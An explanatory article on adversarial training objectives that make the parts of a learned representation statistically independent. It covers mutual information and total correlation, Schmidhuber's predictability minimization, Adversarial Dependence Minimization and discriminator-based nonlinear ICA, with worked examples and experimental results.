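# Adversarial objectives for making parts of a learned representation independent

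## What independence between parts of a representation means

Adversarial independence objectives train a neural network to remove statistical dependence from the numbers it computes. This network, the encoder, turns an input such as a photograph or a row of census data into a representation, a vector of numbers. A second network, the adversary, learns to detect or exploit a dependence that the encoder should remove, and the encoder learns to produce vectors on which the adversary fails. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. The idea became popular after 2014, when generative adversarial networks made training two networks against each other a standard technique.

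A component of a representation is one of its coordinates, or a block of coordinates that the designer treats as a unit. Brakel and Bengio (*Learning Independent Features with Adversarial Nets for Non-linear ICA*, 2017) wanted components that were independent of one another so that they could separate mixed signals, such as two voices and a noise source. Kim and Mnih (*Disentangling by Factorising*, 2018) wanted independence so that each coordinate of an image's representation would follow one feature of the image, such as the position or size of a shape.

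Other researchers want the whole representation to be independent of a named variable S. Edwards and Storkey hid gender in census records while keeping the records useful for predicting income. In *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017) hid the lighting of a face photograph while keeping the person's identity. Hiding S requires training data labeled with the value of S, whereas making components independent of one another requires no labels.

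Independence means the same thing for both goals. Two variables are independent when their joint distribution is the product of their separate distributions, p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Learning the value of one then does not change the distribution of the other.

### Zero correlation, mean independence and full independence

Some conditions weaker than independence are easier to check and easy to mistake for it. The weakest is zero correlation. *Adversarial Dependence Minimization* (De Plaen, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which x₁ is uniform on [−1, 1] and x₂ = x₁². The covariance is E[x₁x₂] − E[x₁]E[x₂] = E[x₁³] − 0 = 0, because the positive and negative cubes cancel, yet x₁ completely determines x₂. Correlation misses this because it measures only linear dependence, and the best straight line through this parabola is flat.

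Compressing data into uncorrelated parts can discard a hidden factor entirely. Principal component analysis, the standard linear method for compressing data, keeps the uncorrelated directions of greatest variance. De Plaen and colleagues apply it to three observed variables, 5v₁, 3cos(2πv₁/√3) and v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are independent hidden factors. The variables are uncorrelated, with variances of 25, 4.5 and 1. When limited to two directions, the method keeps the first two variables. Both are functions of v₁, so the compressed data represent v₁ twice and omit v₂.

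Mean independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. A variable x₂ is mean-independent of x₁ when E[x₂ | x₁] is the same for every value of x₁, so that no function of x₁ predicts x₂ with less squared error than a constant does. In the parabola example, x₂ is not mean-independent of x₁, because E[x₂ | x₁] = x₁². However, x₁ is mean-independent of x₂, because for any given x₂, x₁ is +√x₂ or −√x₂ with equal probability, so E[x₁ | x₂] = 0. A network that predicts x₁ from x₂ under squared error can therefore do no better than output zero.

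Even when two variables are mean independent in both directions, the spread of one, or another feature of its distribution, can still depend on the other. De Plaen and colleagues construct a case where x₁ is uniform on [1, 2] and x₂ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation x₁. As x₁ rises, the mean of x₂ stays at 0 while its variance grows from 1 to 4. Knowing x₁ therefore doesn't help predict x₂, but it does help predict x₂². Under full independence, no transformation of one variable correlates with any transformation of the other. An adversary that can only track averages will therefore miss dependence like that between x₁ and x₂.

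With more than two components, independence between every pair does not guarantee that all the components are independent together. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent and uniform on [0, 1], and let x₃ be the fractional part of their sum. Every pair is independent, yet any two of the three determine the third, so a method that checks coordinates two at a time would miss the dependence. The definition requires mutual independence, p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d), which holds exactly when each component is independent of the vector of all the others.

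### Mutual information and total correlation

To minimise dependence, a method needs a number that is zero under full independence and positive otherwise. Mutual information is the usual choice. It starts from entropy, H(S) = E[−log p(S)], the average uncertainty about S. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The conditional entropy H(S|Z) is the uncertainty about S that remains, on average, once Z is known. Mutual information is the difference:

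I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z).

The mutual information between Z and S equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the joint distribution p(z, s) from the product p(z)p(s), which measures how far the first distribution is from the second. It is zero exactly when Z and S are independent.

Researchers prefer the mutual information I(Z;S) to the score of any particular classifier because of two properties. Rescaling Z, or re-encoding it in any other invertible way, leaves I(Z;S) unchanged, so an encoder cannot lower it by storing the same content in a different format. Further processing of Z also cannot raise it. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2019) shows that if I(Z;S) = 0, every classifier that works from Z makes positive predictions at the same rate for both values of a binary S.

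Total correlation extends the measure to many components. *Information Dropout* (2016) gives it in two equivalent forms: the sum of the components' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, and the divergence between the joint distribution and the product of the separate ones,

TC(z) = Σⱼ H(zⱼ) − H(z) = KL( p(z) ‖ Πⱼ p(zⱼ) ).

For two components, total correlation equals their mutual information. For three, it can detect dependence that pairwise mutual information misses. For example, if two bits are independent fair coin flips and a third is 1 only when the flips differ, every pair of bits has zero mutual information. But the separate entropies add up to 3 ln 2 and the joint entropy is only 2 ln 2, so the total correlation is ln 2. The same paper proposes total correlation as a measure of disentanglement, the property that each component corresponds to one underlying factor of the data.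 However, independent components need not be the true factors.

### Why the calculation is hard

Both quantities are defined in terms of probability densities, but an encoder provides only samples. Kim and Mnih's encoder is one of the easier cases because it outputs a known normal distribution for each image. The distribution of representations over the whole data set is still a mixture with one term per image, so computing its density at a single point requires a pass through all the data. When an encoder outputs a single vector for each input, even that formula is unavailable.

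The number of samples needed to estimate the densities can grow exponentially with dimension. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) give a rough count in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*. If each coordinate spans a range A and the density has features as fine as a, an accurate estimate in K dimensions needs far more than (A/a)^K samples. With features a tenth as wide as the range, ten dimensions require more than ten billion samples. Neural estimators can need far fewer samples, but only when the dependence itself has a low-dimensional structure. In that case, Abdelaleem and colleagues get reliable estimates of mutual information from as few as 256 samples of 500-dimensional synthetic data.

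Sample size also limits how much mutual information anyone can certify. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that a lower bound that holds with high confidence for every distribution will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats on N samples, or about 33 nats for a million samples. This hardly matters for a binary S, because I(Z;S) cannot exceed 0.693 nats, but it can matter for the total correlation of a long vector.

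Estimating mutual information remains an open problem in practice. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared nearest-neighbour, classifier-based and generative estimators and found that none was best in every case. Classifier-based estimators could not reach high values of mutual information, but when the true value was low they stayed accurate with as few as 500 samples. This is somewhat reassuring for methods that aim to drive mutual information towards zero.

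To reduce the dependence during training, the encoder needs a gradient, which indicates how to change its weights. A neural adversary can provide one because it is differentiable, whereas a leading nearest-neighbour estimator, as Brakel and Bengio note, is not. Edwards and Storkey describe the adversary as an "adaptive measure of dependence". It keeps learning as the encoder changes, and its success at any moment is used in place of the dependence itself, which nobody can calculate.

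### What a discriminator's loss measures

The link between the adversary's success and mutual information is exact for a discriminator, an adversary that is a classifier. Suppose it reads Z and outputs a probability q(s|z) for each value s of the named variable. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log q(S|Z), which is low when it gives high probability to the true value. Adding and subtracting log p(S|Z), where p is the true conditional distribution, splits the loss in two:

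E[−log q(S|Z)] = H(S|Z) + E[ KL( p(·|Z) ‖ q(·|Z) ) ].

The divergence on the right is never negative, and it vanishes only when q equals p. So the lowest loss that any discriminator can reach is H(S|Z), and the discriminator that reaches it outputs the true probabilities. Substituting into the definition of mutual information gives

I(Z;S) = H(S) − (lowest possible cross-entropy).

H(S) depends only on the data, so the encoder cannot change it. If the encoder raises the discriminator's lowest possible loss, it therefore lowers I(Z;S) by the same amount. This gives a minimax objective, in which the discriminator minimises the cross-entropy and the encoder maximises it. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (Moyer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) derives the adversarial loss in this way. *FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proves the identity for an S with any finite number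 of values and applies it to a classifier's predictions instead of an intermediate representation.

A small example shows the sizes involved. Let S be a balanced binary variable, and let Z be a single bit that matches S 75% of the time, whichever value S takes. The best discriminator gives probability 0.75 to the value that Z shows. Its loss is −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) = 0.562 nats, against 0.693 for a guess at chance, so 0.131 nats of information about S remain in Z. Other discriminators, reading the same Z, give different figures:

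| Probability given to the value Z shows | Loss (nats) | Information the loss implies (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.612 | 0.081 |
| 0.75 (the optimum) | 0.562 | 0.131 |
| 0.90 | 0.655 | 0.038 |

The representation is the same in every row, but a discriminator with underconfident or overconfident predictions makes it appear to contain less information than it does. The identity requires an optimal discriminator, and any shortfall leads to an underestimate of the remaining information. Edwards and Storkey call it unrealistic to train the adversary to a global optimum at each step, so discriminators fall short in practice, which limits what can be concluded when one predicts poorly.

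The discriminator's loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the encoder is trained to reduce that bound. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) points out that a lower bound is the wrong kind to minimise, because it can fall without the mutual information falling. Moyer and colleagues make the same criticism and avoid the adversary by minimising an upper bound, which forces the mutual information down with it.

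The scale of the loss can also mislead. If Z matched S 55% of the time, the best loss would be 0.688 nats, only 0.005 below chance. Training noise can easily hide a gap that small, even though a classifier could still beat a coin flip by five percentage points. Zhao and colleagues use conditional entropy to derive a lower bound on error. If H is H(S|Z) in bits, anyone who guesses a binary S from Z is wrong at least H / (2 log₂(6/H)) of the time. In the 75% example, H is 0.811 bits and the bound is 14%, well below the true minimum error of 25%.

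When the components of a representation should be independent of one another, there is no separate variable S for an adversary to predict. One approach trains the adversary to predict each component from the others. Another creates a label by shuffling coordinates between examples, then trains a discriminator to tell the shuffled vectors from the encoder's intact ones.

### Collapse

Nothing so far requires the representation to be useful. An encoder that maps every input to the same vector makes H(S|Z) equal to H(S) and gives the components zero total correlation, but the representation holds no information. Random noise unconnected to the input does equally well on the independence term. Without further constraints, the game therefore has a trivial solution available to the encoder, which Zhao and colleagues describe as the encoder's first-mover advantage.

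Every method therefore adds a second term that rewards keeping information. Brakel and Bengio add a decoder, which reconstructs the input from Z, and penalise its error. Xie and colleagues add a network that predicts the task variable Y, such as the identity of a face. Edwards and Storkey combine both in a weighted sum, L = αC + βD + γE, where C is the reconstruction error, D is the dependence that the adversary measures, and E is the prediction error.

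A milder form of collapse involves the scale of the features. Brakel and Bengio had to normalise the features before passing them to the discriminator, because otherwise the values could shrink to zero or grow without limit, and the discriminator might not adapt quickly enough. De Plaen and colleagues also standardise the features, and they add a penalty for any component whose standard deviation falls below 1.

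The choice of preserving term matters more for hiding S than for separating components. A code can represent the input faithfully and still have independent parts. But when the input contains information about S, a decoder that must reconstruct the input from Z alone does worse as S is removed from Z, so the two terms conflict. Moyer and colleagues avoid this by giving the decoder S as an extra input, so that Z doesn't have to contain it.

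Removing information about S conflicts with the task when the task itself depends on S. With ideal networks, Xie and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both arrive at the objective of minimising H(Y|Z) − λH(S|Z), where λ sets how heavily the objective penalises information about S in the representation. If Y and S are unrelated, as with identity and lighting, both terms can reach their best values together. If they are related, as with income and gender, the optimum is a compromise that depends on λ. In the extreme case where Y equals S, the objective reduces to (1 − λ)H(S|Z) and no compromise is possible. The best encoder then keeps everything about S when λ is below 1, and erases S, and therefore all information about the task, when λ is above 1.

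## Making each component unpredictable from the others

If the components of a representation are independent, the best prediction of any one of them, given all the others, is its average. Predictability minimization uses this fact to train an encoder. Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, gave each component yᵢ its own predictor, a small network that takes all the other components as input and outputs a prediction Pᵢ of yᵢ. The predictors minimise their squared error, and the encoder maximises it.

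Schmidhuber's components took values between 0 and 1. He wanted a binary factorial code, in which the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its code bits. Such a code meets three criteria:

- Binary: each component is exactly 0 or 1 for every input.
- Invertible: the code determines the input, so a decoder could reconstruct it.
- Independent: E(yᵢ | all other components) = E(yᵢ) for every i.

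### One objective for encoder and predictors

Schmidhuber first considered a weighted sum with a term for each criterion. A variance term, V, pushes the components towards 0 and 1, and a decoder's reconstruction error enforces invertibility. A third term, H, measures how far the prediction of each component is from that component's mean. The prediction differs from the mean only when the other components contain information about the predicted one. The weights need tuning because the terms conflict. V is largest when every component is 1 for half of the inputs, and few data sets have a factorial code with that property.

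He preferred an objective that needs no weights:

V_C = ½ Σᵢ Σₚ (Pᵢᵖ − yᵢᵖ)²,

where p runs over the training patterns. This is the total loss of the predictors. When each predictor is optimal, it outputs the conditional mean E(yᵢ | all other components), and then V_C = V − H. The encoder therefore raises V_C by making each component vary more, or by making less of that variation predictable. A component that never changes adds nothing to V_C, so the encoder gains nothing by collapsing to a constant output. And because a number between 0 and 1 with a given mean varies most when it is always 0 or 1, the components tend to become binary.

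V_C contains no reconstruction error, so it does not directly enforce invertibility. Schmidhuber conjectured that if the data have a binary factorial code, possibly with some constant spare components, such a code maximises V_C. He could justify this only for special cases. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, cites a 1992 proof by Dayan, Zemel and Pouget, but notes that it covers only binary factorial codes.

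Training alternates between two passes. In the first, the encoder stays fixed while the predictors take several rounds of gradient descent on their squared error. In the second, the predictors stay fixed while the encoder takes a step of gradient ascent on V_C. Backpropagation through the predictors carries the gradient to the encoder, accounting for how a small change in each component affects every prediction error.

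Because the predictors and the encoder use the same objective function, a single backward pass can supply the gradients for all the weights. The predictors' weights then move down the gradient, and the encoder's weights move up it. Schmidhuber did this in his experiments, with a learning rate ten times higher for the predictors than for the encoder.

The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks described predictability minimization as a regulariser, an extra term that accompanies some other task. Schmidhuber rejects this description, pointing out that with V_C the competition between the networks is the only training criterion.

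### Why the predictors must be nonlinear

The three bits from the total correlation example show why. Two of them, y₁ and y₂, are coin flips, and the third, y₃ = y₁ XOR y₂, is 1 only when they differ. The four rows below are equally likely.

| y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Best linear prediction of y₃ | Best nonlinear prediction of y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
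| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A linear predictor of y₃ can do no better than output 0.5 every time, because y₃ is uncorrelated with both y₁ and y₂. Its mean squared error is 0.25, the highest an optimal predictor can have for a component between 0 and 1. A nonlinear predictor can compute y₁ + y₂ − 2y₁y₂, which equals y₃, so its error is zero. The same holds for predicting y₁ or y₂ from the other two.

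With linear predictors, this code would therefore get the highest possible score, even though one of its three bits is entirely redundant. Nonlinear predictors would reduce its score to zero, so the encoder could score higher by changing it. Schmidhuber makes this argument for giving the predictors hidden layers and reports that hidden units improved performance in many of his experiments.

### The 1992 experiments

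Schmidhuber tested the method on tiny artificial data sets, with ten runs of each experiment. The off-line version updates weights only after a full pass through the data set, and it updates the predictors five times for each update of the encoder. The on-line version updates all the networks after every pattern.

| Input patterns | Components | Version | Runs that found a factorial code |
|---|---|---|---|
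| 4, equally likely | 2 | off-line | 8 of 10 |
| 4, equally likely | 2 | on-line | 10 of 10 |
| 16, equally likely | 4 | off-line | 1 of 10 |
| 16, equally likely | 4 | on-line | 9 of 10 |
| 4, equally likely | 3 | off-line | 7 of 10 |
| 4, equally likely | 4 | off-line | 5 of 10 |
| 4, equally likely | 4 | on-line | 10 of 10 |
| 4, unequal | 2 | off-line | 7 of 10 |
| 4, unequal | 3 | off-line | 9 of 10 |

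With 16 patterns, the off-line version found an invertible factorial code in only one of ten runs. In the other nine, the encoder gave some inputs the same code, producing 15 distinct codes in four runs, 13 in three and 12 in two. The on-line version succeeded nine times, each time within 4,000 pattern presentations.

This doesn't show that on-line training is better, because the two experiments also differed in their inputs and number of hidden units. The off-line encoder received 16 input bits, exactly one of which was on for each pattern, and had to learn a four-bit code. The on-line encoder received four bits that took all 16 combinations equally often. Those bits were already a factorial code, so copying them would have solved the problem. Schmidhuber says that he did not intend to compare the two versions.

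When there were more components than the data needed, the successful runs left the spare ones constant. For example, two bits are enough to distinguish four patterns, and in the four-component runs that found a factorial code, two components did not change across inputs. Schmidhuber describes this as an instance of Occam's razor.

The data set with unequal probabilities shows why some runs fail. Both codes below give every pattern its own pair of bits, but only the first is factorial.

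| Pattern | Probability | Factorial code | Non-factorial code |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/9 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| b | 2/9 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| c | 2/9 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| d | 4/9 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the factorial code, each bit is 1 a third of the time, whatever the other bit is, so the best prediction is always 1/3. Over nine presentations, the squared errors add up to 9 × (1/3 × 2/3) = 2 for each bit, or 4 in total. Halving this gives V_C = 2.

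In the non-factorial code, the first bit is 1 four times out of five when the second bit is 1, but only half the time when the second bit is 0. A predictor that uses this dependence reduces the summed error for the first bit to 1.8, while the sum for the second bit is still 2. V_C is therefore 1.9, only 5% below the optimum. Schmidhuber took this to suggest that some local maxima are nearly as high as the global one. His remedy was to restart training from different initial weights. He also suspected that finding factorial codes might be NP-hard in general, in which case no gradient method could be expected to succeed every time.

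Schmidhuber, Eldracher and Foltin (1996) later applied a simplified version of the method to real images in *Semilinear Predictability Minimization Produces Well-Known Feature Detectors*. This version learned to detect edges at particular orientations and dark spots with bright surroundings, similar to detectors found in animal vision. A recent open-source reimplementation, cybertronai's *predictability-min-binary-factors*, recovered four binary factors from eight noisy measurements in all eight of its runs. However, it added a decoder to keep the code informative, and its measurements were linear mixtures of the factors, which standard linear methods separate easily.

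### What squared error misses

The mean of a 0-or-1 component is the probability that it equals 1, so the mean determines its whole distribution. If its conditional mean is the same for all values of the other components, it is fully independent of them. For components that can take any value in a range, a constant conditional mean guarantees only mean independence, as Schmidhuber noted in 1992.

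For example, let the two components be the coordinates of a random point on a circle centred at zero. Given the first coordinate, the second is equally likely to be +s or −s for some value s, so the best prediction is 0. The same holds when predicting the first from the second. Both prediction errors are as high as they would be for independent components of the same variance, yet each coordinate determines the other up to its sign. In Schmidhuber's setting, the encoder could still raise V_C by moving the components towards 0 and 1. If their variance is fixed and they can take any real value, moving them off the circle would not improve the encoder's objective.

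### Adversarial Dependence Minimization

Adversarial Dependence Minimization, the method of De Plaen and colleagues, closes this gap. Their first version, in 2025, kept Schmidhuber's game and standardised the components. The 2026 revision adds a transforming network ψᵢ for each component. This network reads only zᵢ and outputs a new number, ψᵢ(zᵢ), which becomes the predictor's target. The predictor φᵢ estimates it from z₋ᵢ, the vector of all the other components. The loss is

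L = (1/d) Σᵢ E[(ψᵢ(zᵢ) − φᵢ(z₋ᵢ))²],

where d is the number of components. The transforming networks and the predictors both minimise L, and the encoder maximises it. Each transforming network thus learns whichever function of its component the others predict best. On the circle, it can output the square of its coordinate. The predictor can compute that square from the other coordinate, since the two squares add up to the squared radius, and the error falls from its maximum to zero.

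The method standardises the components to mean 0 and variance 1. It does the same to the outputs of the transforming networks, which could otherwise reduce the error to zero by outputting a constant.

De Plaen and colleagues prove that L reaches its maximum exactly when all the components are mutually independent. The proof solves the game from the inside out:

1. With the encoder and the transforming networks fixed, the best predictor outputs the conditional mean E[ψᵢ(zᵢ) | z₋ᵢ]. Since ψᵢ(zᵢ) has variance 1, the remaining error is 1 − Var(E[ψᵢ(zᵢ) | z₋ᵢ]).
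2. The best transforming network makes the subtracted variance as large as possible. The largest value it can reach is the square of the maximal correlation between zᵢ and z₋ᵢ. Maximal correlation is the highest correlation that any function of one variable can have with any function of the other.
3. The loss that remains for the encoder is the average over i of 1 − mCor²(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ), where mCor is the maximal correlation. This average can equal 1 only if every maximal correlation is zero.
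4. Maximal correlation is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. At the maximum, then, each component is independent of the vector of all the others, which is the condition for mutual independence.

Without the transforming networks, there is no second step, and the game rules out only dependence that changes a component's mean. The proof also assumes that the adversaries reach their optimum for each encoder. In practice, De Plaen and colleagues use small two-layer networks and update them one to sixteen times per encoder update, depending on the experiment.

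In their simplest test, they trained a linear encoder and decoder to compress the three observed variables 5v₁, 3cos(2πv₁/√3) and v₂ into two components, with the adversarial loss added. With linear predictors, the encoder dropped v₂, just as principal component analysis does. With nonlinear predictors and transforming networks, it kept 5v₁ and v₂, and so recovered both hidden factors, but it retained a little less variance (26 units instead of 29.5).

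### Measuring the dependence that remains

Badly trained predictors also produce an error near 1, so De Plaen and colleagues check their results with distance correlation, which requires no training. *Measuring and Testing Dependence by Correlation of Distances* (Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov, 2007) defined it for two vectors of any dimensions.

The distance correlation between two variables is calculated from two square tables, one for each variable, containing the distances between every pair of examples. The calculation subtracts the mean of its row and the mean of its column from each entry, then adds the mean of the whole table. The average product of matching entries in the two resulting tables is the squared distance covariance. Dividing this by the geometric mean of the two tables' mean squared entries gives the squared distance correlation, which lies between 0 and 1. Székely and colleagues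 prove that, for variables with finite means, the distance correlation of the underlying distribution is zero only if the variables are independent.

For example, suppose x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and y = x². Their ordinary correlation is zero, but their squared distance correlation is 0.32.

De Plaen and colleagues tested convergence by training an image encoder on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs. The prediction error rose to 1, in line with the theory. The distance correlation between each component and the rest fell far below the level reached by a method that removes only linear correlation. Wider predictors lowered the average distance correlation, from 0.035 with 4 hidden units to 0.015 with 128. Adding a layer to a predictor with 32 hidden units raised it from 0.019 to 0.026, possibly because deeper predictors are harder to train.

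### When independence helps and when it hurts

In a classifier, making the components independent can preserve information that the training labels don't require. De Plaen and colleagues tested this on Clevr-4, a set of 100,000 computer-generated images of objects that vary in shape, texture, colour and number. Each attribute takes one of ten values, chosen independently of the other attributes. They trained one classifier on shape labels alone and another with the adversarial loss added. They froze both encoders and measured how well a nearest-neighbour classifier could predict each attribute from their representations.

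| Attribute | Accuracy without the adversarial loss | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Texture | 25.0% | 81.8% |
| Colour | 16.4% | 98.9% |
| Count | 36.1% | 36.0% |

The average squared distance correlation fell from 0.409 to 0.038. A classifier that needs only shape can repeat information about shape across many components. The adversarial loss penalises this repetition, and the encoder can avoid the penalty by using some components for other features of the image. But the loss doesn't determine which features these are, and accuracy on count did not improve.

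Results were worse in self-supervised learning, which trains an encoder without labels. The encoder learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of a photograph, such as two crops. A second term in the loss must stop it from giving every photograph the same representation. The methods VICReg and Barlow Twins penalise correlations between components for this purpose. De Plaen and colleagues used their adversarial loss instead. They trained the encoder on the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet, then froze it and trained a linear classifier on its representations.

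| Method | Accuracy | Squared distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Dependence Minimization | 65.3% | 0.022 |
| Barlow Twins | 73.2% | 0.128 |
| VICReg | 73.2% | 0.130 |
| BYOL | 74.3% | 0.145 |
| DINO | 75.3% | 0.490 |

The components of their method were by far the least dependent on each other, but its accuracy was 7.9 percentage points below VICReg's. DINO, whose components were the most dependent, had the highest accuracy. De Plaen and colleagues suggest that the information may still be there in a form that a linear classifier can't easily use. Removing all redundancy makes a representation compact, but it may also spread the members of a category over a curved surface that no flat boundary can separate from other categories.

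Making components independent can make a category harder for a linear classifier to identify. For example, if y₁ and y₂ are independent bits and the category is whether they differ, the two bits fully determine the category, but a linear classifier given only these bits gets at most three of the four cases right. Adding a third bit, y₃ = y₁ XOR y₂, would give it the answer directly, but the components would then no longer be independent, so the encoder must leave it out.

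De Plaen and colleagues present this explanation as a possibility and leave open the trade-off between compact and easily read features. Training a nonlinear classifier on the same frozen features could test this explanation by showing whether the gap closes. The ImageNet experiment also used no transforming networks, so it tested the game that guarantees only mean independence.

Zollikofer, Egressy and colleagues (2024) found a similar drop, but their measurements suggest a training problem. In *Beyond Pairwise Correlations*, they adapted predictability minimization to self-supervised learning. They hid a random half of the components and trained a single network to fill them in, instead of training one predictor per component. They compared several predictors on three sets of photographs, again measuring accuracy with a linear classifier.

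| Predictor | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, solved exactly | 92.7% | 70.5% | 79.2% |
| Linear, trained by gradient descent | 90.4% | 67.7% | 76.2% |
| Three layers, trained by gradient descent | 86.7% | 47.7% | 64.3% |
| None | 77.7% | 34.1% | 50.8% |

Every predictor was better than none, but the nonlinear one did much worse than either linear one. Zollikofer and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, when the predictor had two or more layers, the encoder removed less redundancy and lost accuracy. This suggests that greater independence was not what made the features harder to read. How the predictor is trained also seems to matter, since solving exactly for the best linear weights gave better accuracy than gradient descent on all three data sets.

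## Telling joint samples from shuffled samples

Predictability minimization needs a predictor for each component. A single discriminator can test the whole vector at once if it also has shuffled samples, which show what the vector would look like if its components were independent.

Write a batch of representations as the rows of a table, with one column per component, and permute each column separately. Here is a batch of four vectors with two components each:

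| Intact vector | Shuffled vector |
|---|---|
| (1, 10) | (1, 30) |
| (2, 20) | (2, 10) |
| (3, 30) | (3, 40) |
| (4, 40) | (4, 20) |

Shuffling keeps the same values in each column, so the distribution of each component does not change. However, the components of a shuffled vector come from different, unrelated examples. The intact vectors are samples from the joint distribution p(z), and the shuffled ones are approximately samples from the product p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d). If the components are independent, these two distributions are the same, and no discriminator can beat chance. If a discriminator does beat chance, its gradient can be used to train the encoder to remove the dependence that distinguished the intact vectors.

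The approximation improves with batch size. A random permutation leaves one entry in place on average, so in a batch of 64 about one pair in 64 stays intact. Kim and Mnih permute the columns this way and note that statisticians already used this method to test for independence. Brakel and Bengio instead pick a random example for each component, with replacement, so some values repeat and others are left out. They argue that this matters little when batches are large and randomly chosen.

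Brakel and Bengio also tried a second source of independent samples. They used a generator that passes each of several independent random numbers through a separate small network, so its outputs are independent by construction. The generator is trained to match the distribution of each component. This method is harder to train, but they suggest it for data such as time series, where successive examples depend on one another.

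### From a discriminator to a density ratio

Let q(z) be the distribution of intact vectors and q̄(z) the distribution of shuffled ones. The discriminator outputs D(z), its probability that z is intact. Given equal numbers of both kinds, it maximises

E_q[log D(z)] + E_q̄[log(1 − D(z))].

Any particular vector z contributes q(z) log D + q̄(z) log(1 − D) to this sum. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives q(z)/D = q̄(z)/(1 − D), so the best discriminator is

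D*(z) = q(z) / (q(z) + q̄(z)), and therefore D*(z) / (1 − D*(z)) = q(z) / q̄(z).

Total correlation is the average logarithm of this ratio over intact vectors:

TC(z) = E_q[log q(z)/q̄(z)] = E_q[log D*(z)/(1 − D*(z))].

The discriminator thus supplies the ratio of two densities that nobody has to calculate separately.

Two perfectly correlated fair bits make a simple test. The intact pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), each with probability 1/2. Shuffling produces all four pairs, each with probability 1/4. On (0, 0) and (1, 1), the best discriminator outputs (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. The ratio is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2, so the estimate is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. This is the true value, because the separate entropies add up to 2 ln 2 and the joint entropy is ln 2. The best output is 0 on (0, 1) and (1, 0), but these pairs never occur among intact vectors, so they don't enter the average.

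The discriminator takes all the components as input together, so it can also detect dependence that doesn't appear in any pair of them. In the example of two coin flips and a third bit that is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, each of the four intact vectors has probability 1/4. Shuffling gives all eight combinations probability 1/8. The best output on an intact vector is again 2/3, and the estimate is again ln 2, which equals the total correlation.

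A suboptimal discriminator can make the estimate too high or too low. The table below shows this for the two-bit example, with a discriminator that correctly outputs 0 on mismatched pairs but is underconfident or overconfident on matching ones. The last column shows a different estimate, 1 + E_q[log r] − E_q̄[r], which uses the same ratio r = D/(1 − D).

| D on matching pairs | Ratio r | E_q[log r] (nats) | 1 + E_q[log r] − E_q̄[r] (nats) |
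|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.405 | 0.655 |
| 0.67 (the optimum) | 2 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.386 | 0.386 |

The second formula never exceeds the true total correlation, whatever the discriminator does, while the first can be twice the true value. *Discovering and decoding latent mean-field structure with variational autoencoders* (2026) starts from the second formula to measure total correlation, but trains a network to output a bounded version of the ratio, which is numerically more stable than the unbounded ratio.

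### Adversarial nonlinear ICA

Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover independent source signals from measurements that mix them. Brakel and Bengio trained an encoder to undo the mixing, with a decoder to keep the features informative. Each training step has four parts:

1. The encoder turns a batch of measurements X into features Z, and the decoder turns Z into a reconstruction of X.
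2. Resampling Z gives a second batch, Ẑ, with approximately independent components.
3. The discriminator takes a step to increase J = log D(Z) + log(1 − D(Ẑ)).
4. The encoder and decoder take a step to decrease J + λR, where R is the reconstruction error and λ is its weight.

With an optimal discriminator, J measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals. Like total correlation, this divergence is zero only when the parts are independent, but it cannot exceed ln 2. For the two correlated bits it is 0.216 nats. In preliminary experiments, Brakel and Bengio also tried to minimise mutual information itself and found that objective harder to optimise.

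Brakel and Bengio gave the normalised features to the decoder as well as to the discriminator, and added a learned rescaling of each feature for the decoder. Without this step, training sometimes got stuck in degenerate solutions.

They also restricted the decoder to the kind of mixing they expected. In a post-nonlinear mixture, each measurement is a linear combination of the sources passed through its own nonlinear function. The decoder for this case had the same structure, with one linear layer followed by a separate small network for each output. This structure rules out independent features that no post-nonlinear mixture could turn back into the measurements. The encoder was an ordinary network with two hidden layers. A flexible decoder with a constrained encoder did not work well.

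The synthetic test used six sources, including a square wave, several oscillations and two kinds of noise. The speech test used a man's voice, a woman's voice and uniform noise. Brakel and Bengio matched each recovered signal to a source and averaged the absolute correlations, since ICA cannot determine the order or scale of the sources. They compared their method with FastICA, a standard linear method that searches for signals with distributions far from normal, and PNLMISEP, a neural method designed for post-nonlinear mixtures.

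| Mixture | Resampling | Separate generator | FastICA | PNLMISEP | No separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, linear | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | – | 0.528 |
| Synthetic, post-nonlinear | 0.979 | 0.710 | 0.833 | 0.992 | 0.617 |
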